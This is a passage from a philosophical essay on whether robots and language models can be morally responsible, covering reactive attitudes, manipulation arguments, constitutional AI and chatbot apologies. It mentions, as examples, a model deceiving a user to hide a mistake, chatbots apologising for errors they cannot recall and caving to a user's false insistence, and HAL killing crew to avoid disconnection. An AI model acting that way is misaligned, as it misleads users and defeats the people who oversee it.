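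It is unclear whether Ho's extra reason comes from being human or from caring. Suppose an exhausted lifeguard pulls Spooner out and feels nothing for him. If she still has the extra reason, it cannot come from her feelings. If she lacks it, some humans are in the same position as the robot. Ho could answer that the reason comes from her general capacity to care, which would bring him close to Madva.

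Ho also moves quickly from saying that robots have no emotions to saying that they have no will. He thinks it is pointless to resent them because they have no will. But Semler's robot has aims, and it gives people's interests more or less weight in pursuing them. Unless feeling nothing means having no will, Ho has not shown that Maya's resentment is pointless.

Ho allows that some people may choose to have relationships with robots, and compares this to adopting a child. Maya might choose to treat the robot as someone who could answer to her, while Spooner refused. People owe other human beings goodwill without first making such a choice. Ho's robot would therefore belong to the moral community only because someone chose to include it, if at all. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, also gives artificial systems an intermediate place. She thinks they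 can be moral agents in a functional sense but lack the full moral agency of human beings.

### If nobody can detect consciousness

The third premise of the argument for exemption was that the robot cannot feel anything. This is true by stipulation in the example, but nobody could be sure of it about a real robot that behaved so well. Torrance (2014) describes a realist view of consciousness, on which a machine either is or isn't conscious, even if nobody could establish which. If realism is true and responsibility requires consciousness, a machine could be responsible without anyone being able to know. The possibility claim might still be true, but nobody could be certain of the present-day claim.

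In reply to worries about perfect imitation, Smith and Vickers point out that we can't directly observe other people's experiences any more than a robot's. But humans have similar bodies and brains and a common evolutionary history, which is some reason to think they have similar feelings. A silicon robot shares none of these with them. Semler's view has a practical advantage because investigators could examine whether a machine responds to moral reasons without first settling whether it is conscious.

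Madva predicts that people who met a zombie would sooner doubt the scientist who called it one than stop resenting or sympathising with it. He thinks they would, and should, take the objective attitude only if they had conclusive proof. He also leaves open the possibility that anything as complex as a human being must be conscious. If so, a machine with the right internal organisation would feel something, and that organisation would be evidence of feeling. But he warns that people react with strong sympathy even to very simple machines, so their reactions are poor evidence that a machine feels anything.

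Moral practices can depend on whether a machine has feelings, even if nobody can detect them. A woman can care very much whether her husband is faithful, even if he is so careful that she would never find out. Zed's friend cares whether Zed felt sorry, and would have cared even if he had never learned about the spells.

People will have to decide how to treat such machines without knowing whether they feel anything. If Maya exempts a robot that does feel, she ignores guilt and resentment as real as her own. If she holds an unfeeling robot responsible, she may accept an acknowledgement with no feeling behind it and perhaps let its manufacturer off too lightly. She can more safely hold it responsible by asking for its reasons, insisting that it make amends, and no longer trusting it with secrets, because these responses make sense whether or not it feels anything.

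Punishment is harder to justify under this uncertainty. Punishment meant to make the robot suffer is futile if the robot feels nothing, and if the robot does feel, people will be hurting something that they were unsure could be hurt. Sparrow thought that if a robot could properly be punished, people should also hesitate to send it to war in place of soldiers. Cogley tries to avoid the problem by suggesting that robots be built to feel no pain, without the mechanisms that cause it in animals, such as sensors for extreme heat. Instead of punishing these robots in the ordinary sense, people could disable or destroy them in a way that expressed condemnation. But guilt and humiliation can be agonising without bodily injury, and if nobody can detect consciousness, the engineers could not be certain that they had left it out.

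## The robot whose values were chosen by its makers

Even a robot that could feel guilt might not be responsible for its actions if its makers had decided what it would care about. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), the humanoid robot Klara is the devoted companion of a seriously ill girl. Klara comes to believe that a construction machine is causing the illness. She can destroy it only by giving up some of the fluid in her body that she needs to work properly. This would make her less able to care for the girl and would destroy the owners' property, but she thinks the girl will stay ill otherwise.

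Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, concludes that Klara would not be responsible for the harm she caused. Someone could agree for two different reasons. One is that Klara is determined, because her program and surroundings fix what she will do. The other is that her makers chose her values. If a bolt of lightning assembled an exact copy of Klara from scrap, the copy would be just as determined, but nobody would have chosen its values. If engineers added a randomiser to Klara, she would no longer be determined, but her makers would still have chosen her values.

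### Free will in a deterministic machine

A Strawsonian has little reason to worry about determinism, because people exempt each other for incapacities and not for being determined. However, Strawson accepted in 1995 that a responsible agent must have been able to do otherwise. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a computer running a fixed program could have this ability, although it may seem obvious that it never does.

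List thinks an agent has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on intentional states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning it could take more than one course of action. And it must have causal control, meaning its intentional states make the difference to what it does. When a committee member raises her hand to vote, for example, her intention makes the difference if she would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

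The condition about alternative possibilities is the hardest for a deterministic machine to meet. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the machine. A complete description of its circuits may allow only one next step. But many different states of the circuits fit the same beliefs and goals, and they may lead to different actions, so at the level of beliefs and goals the machine has a choice. List thinks this is the level that matters for free will, in human beings as well as machines. An incompatibilist will object that the circuits are still in one particular state, which settles what happens. List replies that we cannot explain what people do without treating them as choosing between options, and that the success of such explanations is evidence that the options are real.

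He would not attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, because people can explain both perfectly well without mentioning choices. He thinks we have good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but he does not try to settle whether any current system has free will.

List also holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought, which responsibility requires. His conditions do not include consciousness or restrict where an agent's desires come from. He points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, nobody would have it. Klara could therefore have free will in his sense even though her makers chose her values.

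List's approach owes a great deal to Daniel Dennett. Dennett's much earlier essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which the MIT Press republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), discusses HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett says that a responsible agent must have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can criticise its own habits of thought. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue showed little sign of such beliefs and desires, although Dennett insists that it, and not its designers, beat Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. HAL does seem to have them, so Dennett considers what might excuse him. HAL may have gone mad, or have killed in self-defence because the crew planned to disconnect him.

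Dennett also considers whether HAL's training amounted to brainwashing. He thinks training becomes brainwashing when the trainee can no longer think for himself, that is, when he is no longer open to reasons and new evidence. If HAL is open to them now, his training by other people does not excuse him. Delarivière, in *Artificial Free Will*, draws the same conclusion for machines in general. He holds that an action is up to a machine if the machine's own programming produced it, however the machine acquired that programming.

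### Pereboom's four cases

The manipulation argument challenges this indifference to the past. In its best-known version, from 2001, the philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four ways a man called Plum might come to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each case Plum can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill.

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain while he is deliberating, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.
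2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day make this decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, where earlier causes made his decision inevitable.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible. It can hardly matter, for instance, whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that compatibilism is false.

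A compatibilist has to resist this argument at some point. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) uses the philosopher Michael McKenna's names for the two ways to do this. Compatibilists who give a hard-line reply hold that Plum is responsible even though someone manipulated him. Harry Frankfurt takes this line because he thinks it matters what sort of person someone is, not how he became one. Those who give a soft-line reply accept that the manipulated Plum is not responsible, and look for something in his history that ordinary people's histories lack.

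Fischer thinks the reasoning that leads to the murder is not Plum's own in the first case, where the neuroscientists interfere with him as an adult, but is his own in the second, where they programme him at the start of his life. Robots resemble Plum in the second case, since their makers give them values before they have any others. If Fischer is right, Klara could be responsible.

### Design as manipulation

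Courtenage disagrees, and his argument depends on distinguishing between limiting what someone can do and shaping what he wants. If a man secretly blocks all your options except those that would hurt your neighbour, you may still be responsible for the one you take, because you may really have wanted to hurt her. But if he alters your beliefs and desires until you cannot conceive of doing anything else, you no longer choose freely. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, because the victims do what they want without knowing that someone else has arranged their wants.

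For Courtenage, designing a machine has the same effect. A company that sells robot companions for children needs some assurance that they will look after the children, so it has to decide what goals they have and how they make choices. He thinks this excuses a machine permanently. Adding a randomiser would not help, because the machine would also be designed to obey it. Letting the machine rewrite its own program would not help either, because it would use the values it started with to decide what to change.

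The comparison between a machine and a manipulated person is weakest in Courtenage's claim that both are unaware of what makes them choose. Klara knows that someone made her to keep a child company, and a manufacturer could tell a robot everything about its design.

Courtenage's treatment of companies, which people also design, raises another difficulty. He thinks that a company can be responsible because its members have wills of their own that are not subject to its design, and that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. But a machine that learns may pick up many of its beliefs and preferences from people and events that its makers never chose. Courtenage would answer that the design determines how the machine learns. That is true, but a company's founders also decide how its members make decisions.

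Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even a robot with every capacity that responsibility requires would not be responsible, because its history as a product of engineering deprives it of autonomy. This argument does not depend on secrecy. They had set out the reasoning in 2016, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, using an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele.

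Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more than her work, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, this difference in autonomy must come from their histories.

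Unlike Beth, whose values were replaced by brainwashers, a new robot has no earlier values to replace, and many philosophers think this difference matters. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes "bypassing" views, on which manipulation is a problem partly because it bypasses a person's capacities for control over her mental life. A robot's makers cannot bypass capacities that do not yet exist. But Mele extends his account to an agent that a devil creates with its values already in place. He counts these values as compelled if the agent cannot get rid of them and did not arrange to have them.

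Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots that learn. A robot needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, a rule that scores its results. The robot may learn to behave in ways that surprise its programmers, but it does so in pursuit of an objective that they gave it and it cannot discard.

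Hakli and Mäkelä's argument seems to prove too much. They say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. A newborn baby wants food, warmth and company before it has any control over its mental life, and few adults can reason themselves out of minding pain or loving their children. If actions that grow out of such desires are not autonomous, very little that people do is autonomous. If they can be autonomous because adults reflect on these desires and decide how to act on them, a robot that could do the same should also be able to act autonomously.

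### Upbringing and Robert Harris

Defenders of machine responsibility often answer the manipulation argument by saying that parents and teachers choose children's values too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence is what matters. They imagine a boy who adopts the values of his domineering father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uncomfortable, rethinks his life and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that one could imagine this story about a robot. But they had already granted, for the sake of argument, that their robot could reflect critically on its values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. A robot with that ability could do much of what the soldier's son did. The son presumably did not give up all his earlier values either, since he must have drawn on some concern about suffering that he already had.

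Gary Watson's 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* discusses the real case of Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. Most people who hear this are appalled. Watson then describes Harris's childhood, which included a violent father, a mother who came to reject him, and rape in youth detention. He finds that this history complicates the outrage rather than simply replacing it with pity. Readers see Harris as both a victim and a murderer, and find it hard to keep both in view. They may also suspect that they would have become like him in his place.

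Harris's childhood explains his malice toward his victims but does not show that he lacked it. If he is still at least partly responsible despite that childhood, then a bad origin is not enough to exempt someone, and the same should hold for a robot. Nobody set out to make Harris a murderer, whereas the robot's makers chose its values. But if Harris's parents had deliberately raised him to kill, most people would blame them too and would not think much better of him.

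Gudmunsen thinks that deliberate design does make a difference, because an agent cannot be responsible for an action if another agent's action is its causal source. The causal source is whatever has the strongest and most reliable connection with the action. Parents usually influence their children too loosely to be the source of most of what the children do as adults, but a cult that indoctrinates a child from birth might well be the source. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing machines are responsible, because their design is the source of most of their actions. A machine that evolved in a simulated environment might be responsible if its designers left enough to evolution.

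Gudmunsen accepts an odd consequence of the principle. If Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through a natural electrical field, she can be responsible for acting on them, but if somebody arranged the field to give her those values, she cannot be. Beth has the same values in both cases and would treat a neglected friend with the same indifference. If somebody arranged the field, the friend has another person to resent, but that does not seem to be a reason to stop resenting Beth. Delarivière observes that responsibility is not a fixed quantity for people to divide. If a man tells a friend that he plans to shoot the president, and the friend gives him a gun, the friend is responsible for helping and the gunman is no less responsible for the shooting.

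### A robot that cannot act badly

Susan Wolf's work on the asymmetry between praise and blame suggests that Klara could deserve credit for damaging herself to save the girl, even if her makers left her unable to do anything else. Wolf holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone too kind to be cruel has that ability and deserves praise for using it, while someone who cannot see why he should not hurt a child lacks it and does not deserve blame.

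Wolf's best-known example of the second kind is JoJo, a cruel dictator's son who grows up at his father's side and comes to share all his values. JoJo has people tortured on a whim, does what he wants, and is happy to be the person he is. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. Her doubt is based on his present inability, and his upbringing matters because it caused that inability.

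On this view Klara could deserve praise even though her makers guaranteed her kindness, provided she acts for the right reasons, which would depend on whether she sees the girl's illness as bad for the girl. If Klara would be indifferent to any other sick child, her devotion would look more like a guard dog's loyalty than kindness. List would describe her inability differently. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other when the authorities told him to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

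The asymmetry is less helpful to anyone who wants to blame a machine. If engineers built a robot that could not understand why cruelty is wrong, it would be in JoJo's position. A machine would be blameworthy only if it could see what was right and do it, but did not.

### A language model with written principles

Some developers train language models towards a written statement of the character and values they want. Anthropic's researchers described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and further training makes answers that fit those principles more likely.

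In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) argues that language models can have a compatibilist form of free will. Porter gave a model moral dilemmas with its randomness switched off, so that the same input always produced the same output, and found that it revised its judgements in response to new considerations. This is relevant to the worry about determinism, but one of Porter's criteria is that a system's decisions should be consistent with its encoded values. A critic like Courtenage would say that this consistency shows only that the manipulation worked.

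Courtenage himself allows that a very general design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which must learn how from happy people. He compares it to a person whose educators have influenced her but left her enough freedom to live a decent life. He does not say how general a design must be to leave a machine enough freedom.

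Written principles may be a loose design of this kind, since an instruction to be honest and kind does not settle what to tell a frightened patient who asks about her chances. But a general instruction can also be very restrictive. "Always protect the company's profits" is as general as "be honest", and a model that could never question it would not be free in any useful sense. The freedom that matters seems to depend on whether the model can interpret its principles, weigh them against each other and recognise when one is mistaken.

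A model can read and criticise its own principles, so its design need not be covert. But training has also shaped the standards it would use to criticise them, just as the brainwashers gave Beth the standards by which she approves of her new values. Developers also have more control than parents do, because they can test a model and retrain it if it turns out too timid or too flattering. They also have good reason to stop users from arguing a model out of its values, and doing so makes those values harder to shed. That counts against the model on Hakli and Mäkelä's view, but we don't think less of a person's honesty because no argument would shake it.

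The manipulation argument applies least well to a model's worst behaviour. Pereboom's neuroscientists wanted Plum to kill White. But if developers train a model to be honest and it deceives a user to hide a mistake, the deception goes against the values they chose. One could still say the training was faulty, and Gudmunsen would add that designers can be the causal source of actions they never intended. Even so, if the model understood why it should not deceive the user and could have been honest, its developers' intention that it be honest would be a poor excuse.

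### Whether Strawson can take history into account

Strawson's later conditions for responsibility do not include any requirement about where an agent's attitudes came from. His 1962 lecture is less clear, because several of its examples could be read as exempting people for their past, whatever they are like now. These include people who were hypnotized, whose minds someone systematically perverted, or whose formative circumstances were particularly unfortunate. But Strawson explains exemption by incapacity, so a terrible childhood matters as evidence or a cause of incapacity. Someone who came through the same childhood without the incapacity would not be exempt.

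This gives a Strawsonian a way to treat Beth and Klara differently. If Beth neglects a sick friend soon after the brainwashing, someone could say that she isn't herself, which is one of Strawson's pleas. The friend knew what Beth was like before, and can see the neglect as the brainwashers' doing. Nobody can say this of Klara, because there was no earlier Klara with different values. The plea may also lose its force for Beth if she lives by her new values for twenty years, since her friends would probably come to treat them as hers.

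The case of Harris suggests that history can also affect reactive attitudes directly. Watson's readers feel differently about Harris after they learn about his childhood, although his attitude to his victims was what they had thought. A Strawsonian could therefore say that history makes resentment less appropriate, or mixes it with pity, without removing it. People might feel similarly about a robot that a company built to be cruel. This would be a reason to soften blame, but it would not show that everything with a designer is exempt.

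Anyone who wants that stronger conclusion needs a theory like Mele's or Gudmunsen's, which requires an agent's values to have the right kind of origin. Strawson's theory does not include this requirement, but it does not rule it out either. Whether to add it may depend partly on what people think responsibility is. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021) suggests that some philosophers do not share Mele's intuitions about manipulation because they have a different conception of responsibility. Klara has very little responsibility if that means deserving credit for having become the person she is, but it is much less clear why her makers' choices should exempt her if it means being open to resentment for how she treats others.

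Those choices may still make the makers responsible. If a company built a robot to despise its owner's rivals and the robot humiliated one of them, that rival could resent the company for wanting this to happen. Whether he could also resent the robot would depend on whether it understood why humiliating him was wrong and was able to stop.

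## The chatbot that apologises

Owen takes a blood thinner, which he mentions early in a long conversation with a chatbot about his health. Much later he asks what to take for back pain. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on blood thinners, and Owen ends up in hospital. When he gets home, he berates the chatbot. It replies that he has every right to be angry, that it should have taken the blood thinner into account, that it is deeply sorry, and that it will be more careful in future.

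The chatbot's makers presumably wanted it to give safe advice, so Owen cannot attribute the mistake to values they chose for it. He may well have a complaint against the company, but he directed his anger at the chatbot, which appeared to accept it. If the present-day claim is true of language models, it should hold in ordinary exchanges like this one, and that depends on whether there was anyone to receive Owen's blame.

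### Blame as a demand on someone

In *Free Will XI*, his lecture notes on Watson's 1987 essay, Holton explains that Strawson's theory accounts for excuses more easily than exemptions. Someone with an excuse has shown no ill will, but a four-year-old who kicks his sister out of spite has shown it, and people still don't resent him as they would an adult. Watson's explanation is that resentment is a form of address. People who resent a wrongdoer are demanding reasonable regard from him, which makes sense only if he can understand the demand. A four-year-old does not yet understand it well enough.

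Watson saw that this might make extreme evil its own excuse, if the worst people cannot take moral demands seriously. One way to avoid this problem is to distinguish understanding a demand from accepting it. A man who knows what his victim is complaining about, and sneers, has understood the complaint even though he rejects it. For the same reason, a well-argued refusal to apologise might be better evidence than an apology that the chatbot understood Owen.

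Stephen Darwall's account of the "second-person standpoint" adds the idea of authority. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, explain it with Darwall's example of someone standing on your foot. You could point out that it hurts, which gives anyone who can stop the pain a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off because he has no right to stand there. This second reason depends on your authority to make the demand and on his accountability to you. When you make the demand, you assume that he can recognise your authority and hold himself to what you demand, and that he could make similar demands of you. Owen, too, was demanding that the chatbot answer to him for how it had treated him, as well as reporting a drug interaction.

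Macnamara, whose view of guilt and amends Gogoshin had to answer, sets out the reasoning behind such accounts. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, she calls it the argument from communication:

1. A morally responsible agent must be a suitable target of blame.
2. Resentment and indignation, the central forms of blame, address the wrongdoer.
3. Someone is a suitable addressee only if he can give the response that the address seeks.
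4. Resentment and indignation seek a sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt that the wrongdoer expresses through apology and amends.
5. Giving that response requires moral competence, the ability to appreciate why the wrong mattered.
6. So a morally responsible agent must have moral competence.

The second step matters a great deal for machines. Macnamara compares blame to telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the demand has failed, because it was addressed to the children. Suppose an engineer reads Owen's complaint and changes the chatbot so that it checks for drug interactions. Owen may be very pleased, but his demand has still failed, because the engineer responded in the chatbot's place, as the grandmother did in the children's.

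T. M. Scanlon objects that people often keep their resentment to themselves, and a private feeling communicates nothing. Macnamara replies that a message can exist before anyone sends it, like an email in the drafts folder or a "No Trespassing" sign still in the garage. Owen's resentment would therefore be a message to the chatbot even if he never typed a word.

She also mentions the objection that the response we seek when we blame someone might require less than moral competence. She does not try to answer it, because nobody had yet made it. A more modest version is that we might seek something other than guilt. *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) treats blame that one person communicates to another as the basic kind, and takes its point to be bringing the two people's moral understanding closer together. A machine that came to see why it should have taken more care would give Owen some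 of that, whether or not it felt guilty, but it would still need moral understanding.

After his remark about quarrelling, Strawson adds that if your attitude towards someone is wholly objective, "You can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him." This fits chatbots uncomfortably well. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams takes it to mean that participant attitudes belong only in relationships where both parties can reason together and contest the norms that bind them. Williams thought in 2023 that ChatGPT could only pretend to do this. But Williams also describes feelings that go beyond seeing machines as things to be managed, such as feeling manipulated by an app or disturbed by a chatbot's indifference to truth. Williams therefore suggests a third stance, between the participant stance and the objective attitude, in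 which people appraise machines morally without holding them fully responsible. This describes Owen's anger rather well, although it leaves open whether he would be right to hold the chatbot fully responsible.

### What the apology lacks

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that chatbots cannot really apologise. They begin with real examples. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, and asked what the topic had been. When another user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, Gemini blamed "a subconscious bias on my part".

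They compare these replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Someone who makes one gets the facts right and accepts responsibility for a wrong that was theirs. They acknowledge each harm instead of confessing to a smaller one, and name the moral principle they broke, which the victim shares. They address the victim directly, as a moral agent, and their regret is unconditional. They commit to reform and redress, mean what they say, and feel appropriate emotions such as sorrow and guilt.

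A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues think chatbot apologies are always rote, however elaborate. Most of the features on Smith's list concern the person apologising, not the words. Owen's chatbot got the facts right and said what it should have done, but if it does not regret anything or intend to do better, its words only resemble those of someone who does.

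Smith's list describes an ideal that most human apologies fall short of, so it cannot show that chatbots do not apologise at all. Magnus and colleagues offer two further arguments about language. The first is that apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, and so requires a certain standing as well as beliefs. The second is that apologising requires beliefs about oneself. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that *they* are angry, whereas a chatbot uses the word "I" because it was common in its training text.

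There is now some evidence against the second argument. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) surveys experiments on whether language models can report on themselves. Researchers have trained models to behave in a particular way and found that the models could then describe that tendency when asked. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether this affected the model's reports about its own states. He found a limited and very unreliable ability to introspect. This suggests that a model's use of "I" can sometimes reflect something about the model itself, but it falls far short of showing that "I am sorry" does.

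Magnus and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that a user's complaint is often enough to make a chatbot apologise, even if the complaint is groundless. Copilot apologised for an answer despite having no record of the answer, its topic or whether it was wrong. If a person did this, we would think he wanted to smooth things over and didn't much care whether he had wronged anyone. Owen could test his chatbot by falsely telling it that it had wronged him. If it apologised just as much, he could learn very little from its first apology.

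They also argue that moral agency requires plans and lasting relationships, which a chatbot cannot have if it loses everything when the user closes the window. They acknowledge that better versions could already draw on earlier conversations. Memory would help, because a promise to be more careful is worthless if the chatbot forgets it. But they think a chatbot that did better next time would not necessarily have had a change of heart, since the improvement might have nothing to do with the apology.

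They do think that chatbot apologies could be useful. If a chatbot apologised more seriously for worse mistakes, and kept to its answer when it had made none, users could tell from its apologies how bad an error was. The chatbot could also credibly signal that it would avoid similar errors, or warn users not to rely on it where it often fails. They say users should still know that the chatbot is a machine that feels no remorse, and they mention the suggestion that chatbots should not use first-person pronouns at all.

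These are the uses of a good warning light, but they also require some of the abilities needed for a sincere apology, such as recognising one's own mistake and judging how serious it was. Magnus and colleagues are right that better wording would not create an agent, but a system that could reliably do all this would have some of those abilities too.

### Whether a model owns what it says

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be morally responsible because they cannot make commitments. A person who promises to be more careful understands that she has taken on a commitment. If she is careless again, she can recognise that she has broken her word, and admit it or make excuses. Keshet thinks this requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if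 the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. He thinks a language model's statements, too, have meaning only because people interpret them.

He supports this by describing how the models work. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. If Owen had made the same complaint twice, he might have received a promise the first time and only sympathy the second. Keshet says this variation is not a choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of anything.

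Keshet is right about randomness, but few defenders of machine responsibility rely on it, and Porter switched it off in the experiment. We also cannot tell directly from a system's smallest steps whether it responds to reasons. People make promises even though no neuron endorses anything when it fires. List's reply to determinism, that choices belong to a higher level of description than circuits do, applies here too. Keshet would answer that we already know human beings have commitments, whereas with a model we have only the steps and the text. That is a fair demand for evidence, but it is weaker than his claim that the design precludes commitment.

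Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, but developers then commonly sample answers from the model and reinforce the better ones. A model trained this way no longer just predicts what people would write. Learning from rewards does not show that the model has commitments, however, since dogs can learn that way too.

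He gives a better reason when he considers models that produce moral arguments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. A barrister also argues both sides in different cases, but she has views of her own, which show in how she lives. The equivalent for a model would be to act on what it tells Owen about safety when it books his appointments or orders his medicine. Researchers can investigate whether a model does this, and sampling does not guarantee that they will find a mismatch.

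*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a position between Keshet's and the view that chatbots have minds like ours. It argues for attributing some mental states to language models, without claiming they have rich mental lives or work much as human minds do. On such a view, Owen's chatbot might believe that ibuprofen is dangerous with blood thinners, but that would not settle whether it cared about the danger to Owen.

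### Pretending that someone is there

If Keshet is right, Owen was talking to nobody. Van der Rijt and colleagues think that this kind of conversation can be a failure of self-respect. People complain to a chatbot or ask it for advice as if it were another moral agent. Respect between moral agents has to be mutual, and current chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities to return it. Someone who treats a chatbot as having authority over him, or pleads with it to recognise his own authority, acts in a way that does not fit his dignity.

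This seems too severe for a man who swears at a chatbot in his kitchen. It is more plausible if his insurer makes him argue with a chatbot to avoid paying someone to listen to him. He is then entitled to an answer from someone who is accountable to him, and gets an imitation of one. In either case, the argument assumes that chatbots lack the capacities for mutual respect. If they are not members of the moral community, it explains what would be wrong with treating them as members, but it gives no further reason to think they aren't.

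The philosopher Tom Roberts has a more relaxed view. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he argued in 2026 that people often treat chatbots as fictional characters. They make believe that the chatbot has thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a novel. Unlike that character, the chatbot answers back, has no author in the usual sense, and can discuss today's news. This would explain why people confide in a chatbot for months and then wipe its memory without guilt. In an earlier paper, *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) considered what people imagine chatbots are doing when nobody is talking to them. Roberts says that users do not worry about chatbots being bored or lonely.

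On Roberts's account, Owen can at most pretend to quarrel, as Strawson said. But Owen really went to hospital, and he wants real amends. Magnus and colleagues explain why pretence helps less with an apology than elsewhere. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but that people can learn about the world by pretending they mean something. Astronomers do something similar when they use Orion's belt to find a star without believing in a hunter in the sky. Owen may learn something about ibuprofen by pretending that the chatbot is telling him about it, but pretending that it is sorry teaches him nothing about anything outside the pretence.

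Not every user is pretending, either. Magnus and colleagues note that Replika, a companion chatbot, is advertised as "the AI companion who cares", which invites users to believe that it does. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that comparing chatbots to fiction is illuminating, but denies that the comparison removes worries about users becoming dependent, deluded or easy to exploit.

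Users' attitudes cannot settle whether a chatbot has a mind, since someone could read a real person's letters as if they were a novel. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether "characters", the person-like things with apparently stable dispositions that language models simulate, have minds. They discuss Jonathan Birch's view that these characters are only projections in the user's mind. Roberts's own argument against machine minds is that feeling, perceiving and acting seem closely connected to having a living body.

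### The case for partial membership

Someone who wants to defend the present-day claim should begin with what a chatbot can do besides apologise. Suppose Owen's chatbot can explain why it recommended ibuprofen, and disputes the unfair parts of his complaint. It also saves a note about the blood thinner and what went wrong. A month later he asks about a cold remedy, and it tells him to avoid one brand because it contains ibuprofen. His complaint has changed how it treats him, and it can say why. Strawson allowed that children become responsible by degrees, and a defender could say that this chatbot has some of what a responsible adult has.

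*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for something like this. Fleig-Goldstein agrees with Keshet that responsibility depends on commitments, but thinks researchers can test for them without first finding out what a system believes or feels. The test is whether the system keeps pursuing a goal as well as it can when someone changes the conditions it works under. He calls this ability meta-reflection.

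Commitments in this sense come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when there is nothing else on the menu, another only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. The first two have limits, which show how strong their commitments are. Fleig-Goldstein would call the third vegan's commitment absolute, because she never gives way. He does not rank commitments by counting the conditions under which someone gives way, because hunger and embarrassment are hard to compare. One commitment is stronger than another only if it fails under some of the same conditions and no others, so two commitments may have no ranking.

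Fleig-Goldstein finds that language models have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 (2020) would say that 3 + 3 is 6, then agree that it was 7 if the user insisted. GPT-4 stuck to the right answer. He takes this as a limited commitment to the norms of rationality, because GPT-4 usually defers to users but did not when deferring conflicted with the truth. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when someone asked for a room without one, apologised when told, and drew another elephant. One mistake would prove little, but repeating it after every apology suggests that the system cannot correct itself.

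Fleig-Goldstein also asks what caused a failure. A driver who misses a speed limit sign because another car is dangerously overtaking him has an excuse. If he misses it because he is upset about work, he deserves a ticket but should keep his licence. If he keeps driving drunk, he should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks people will have to sort machines' failures in a similar way, mainly by asking whether the machine could reasonably improve, and that human cases will often be a poor guide. Owen's chatbot may have failed because language models tend to lose track of information in the middle of a long text. A pharmacist who forgot what Owen had told her ten minutes earlier would probably have been careless, but it is much less clear that the chatbot was.

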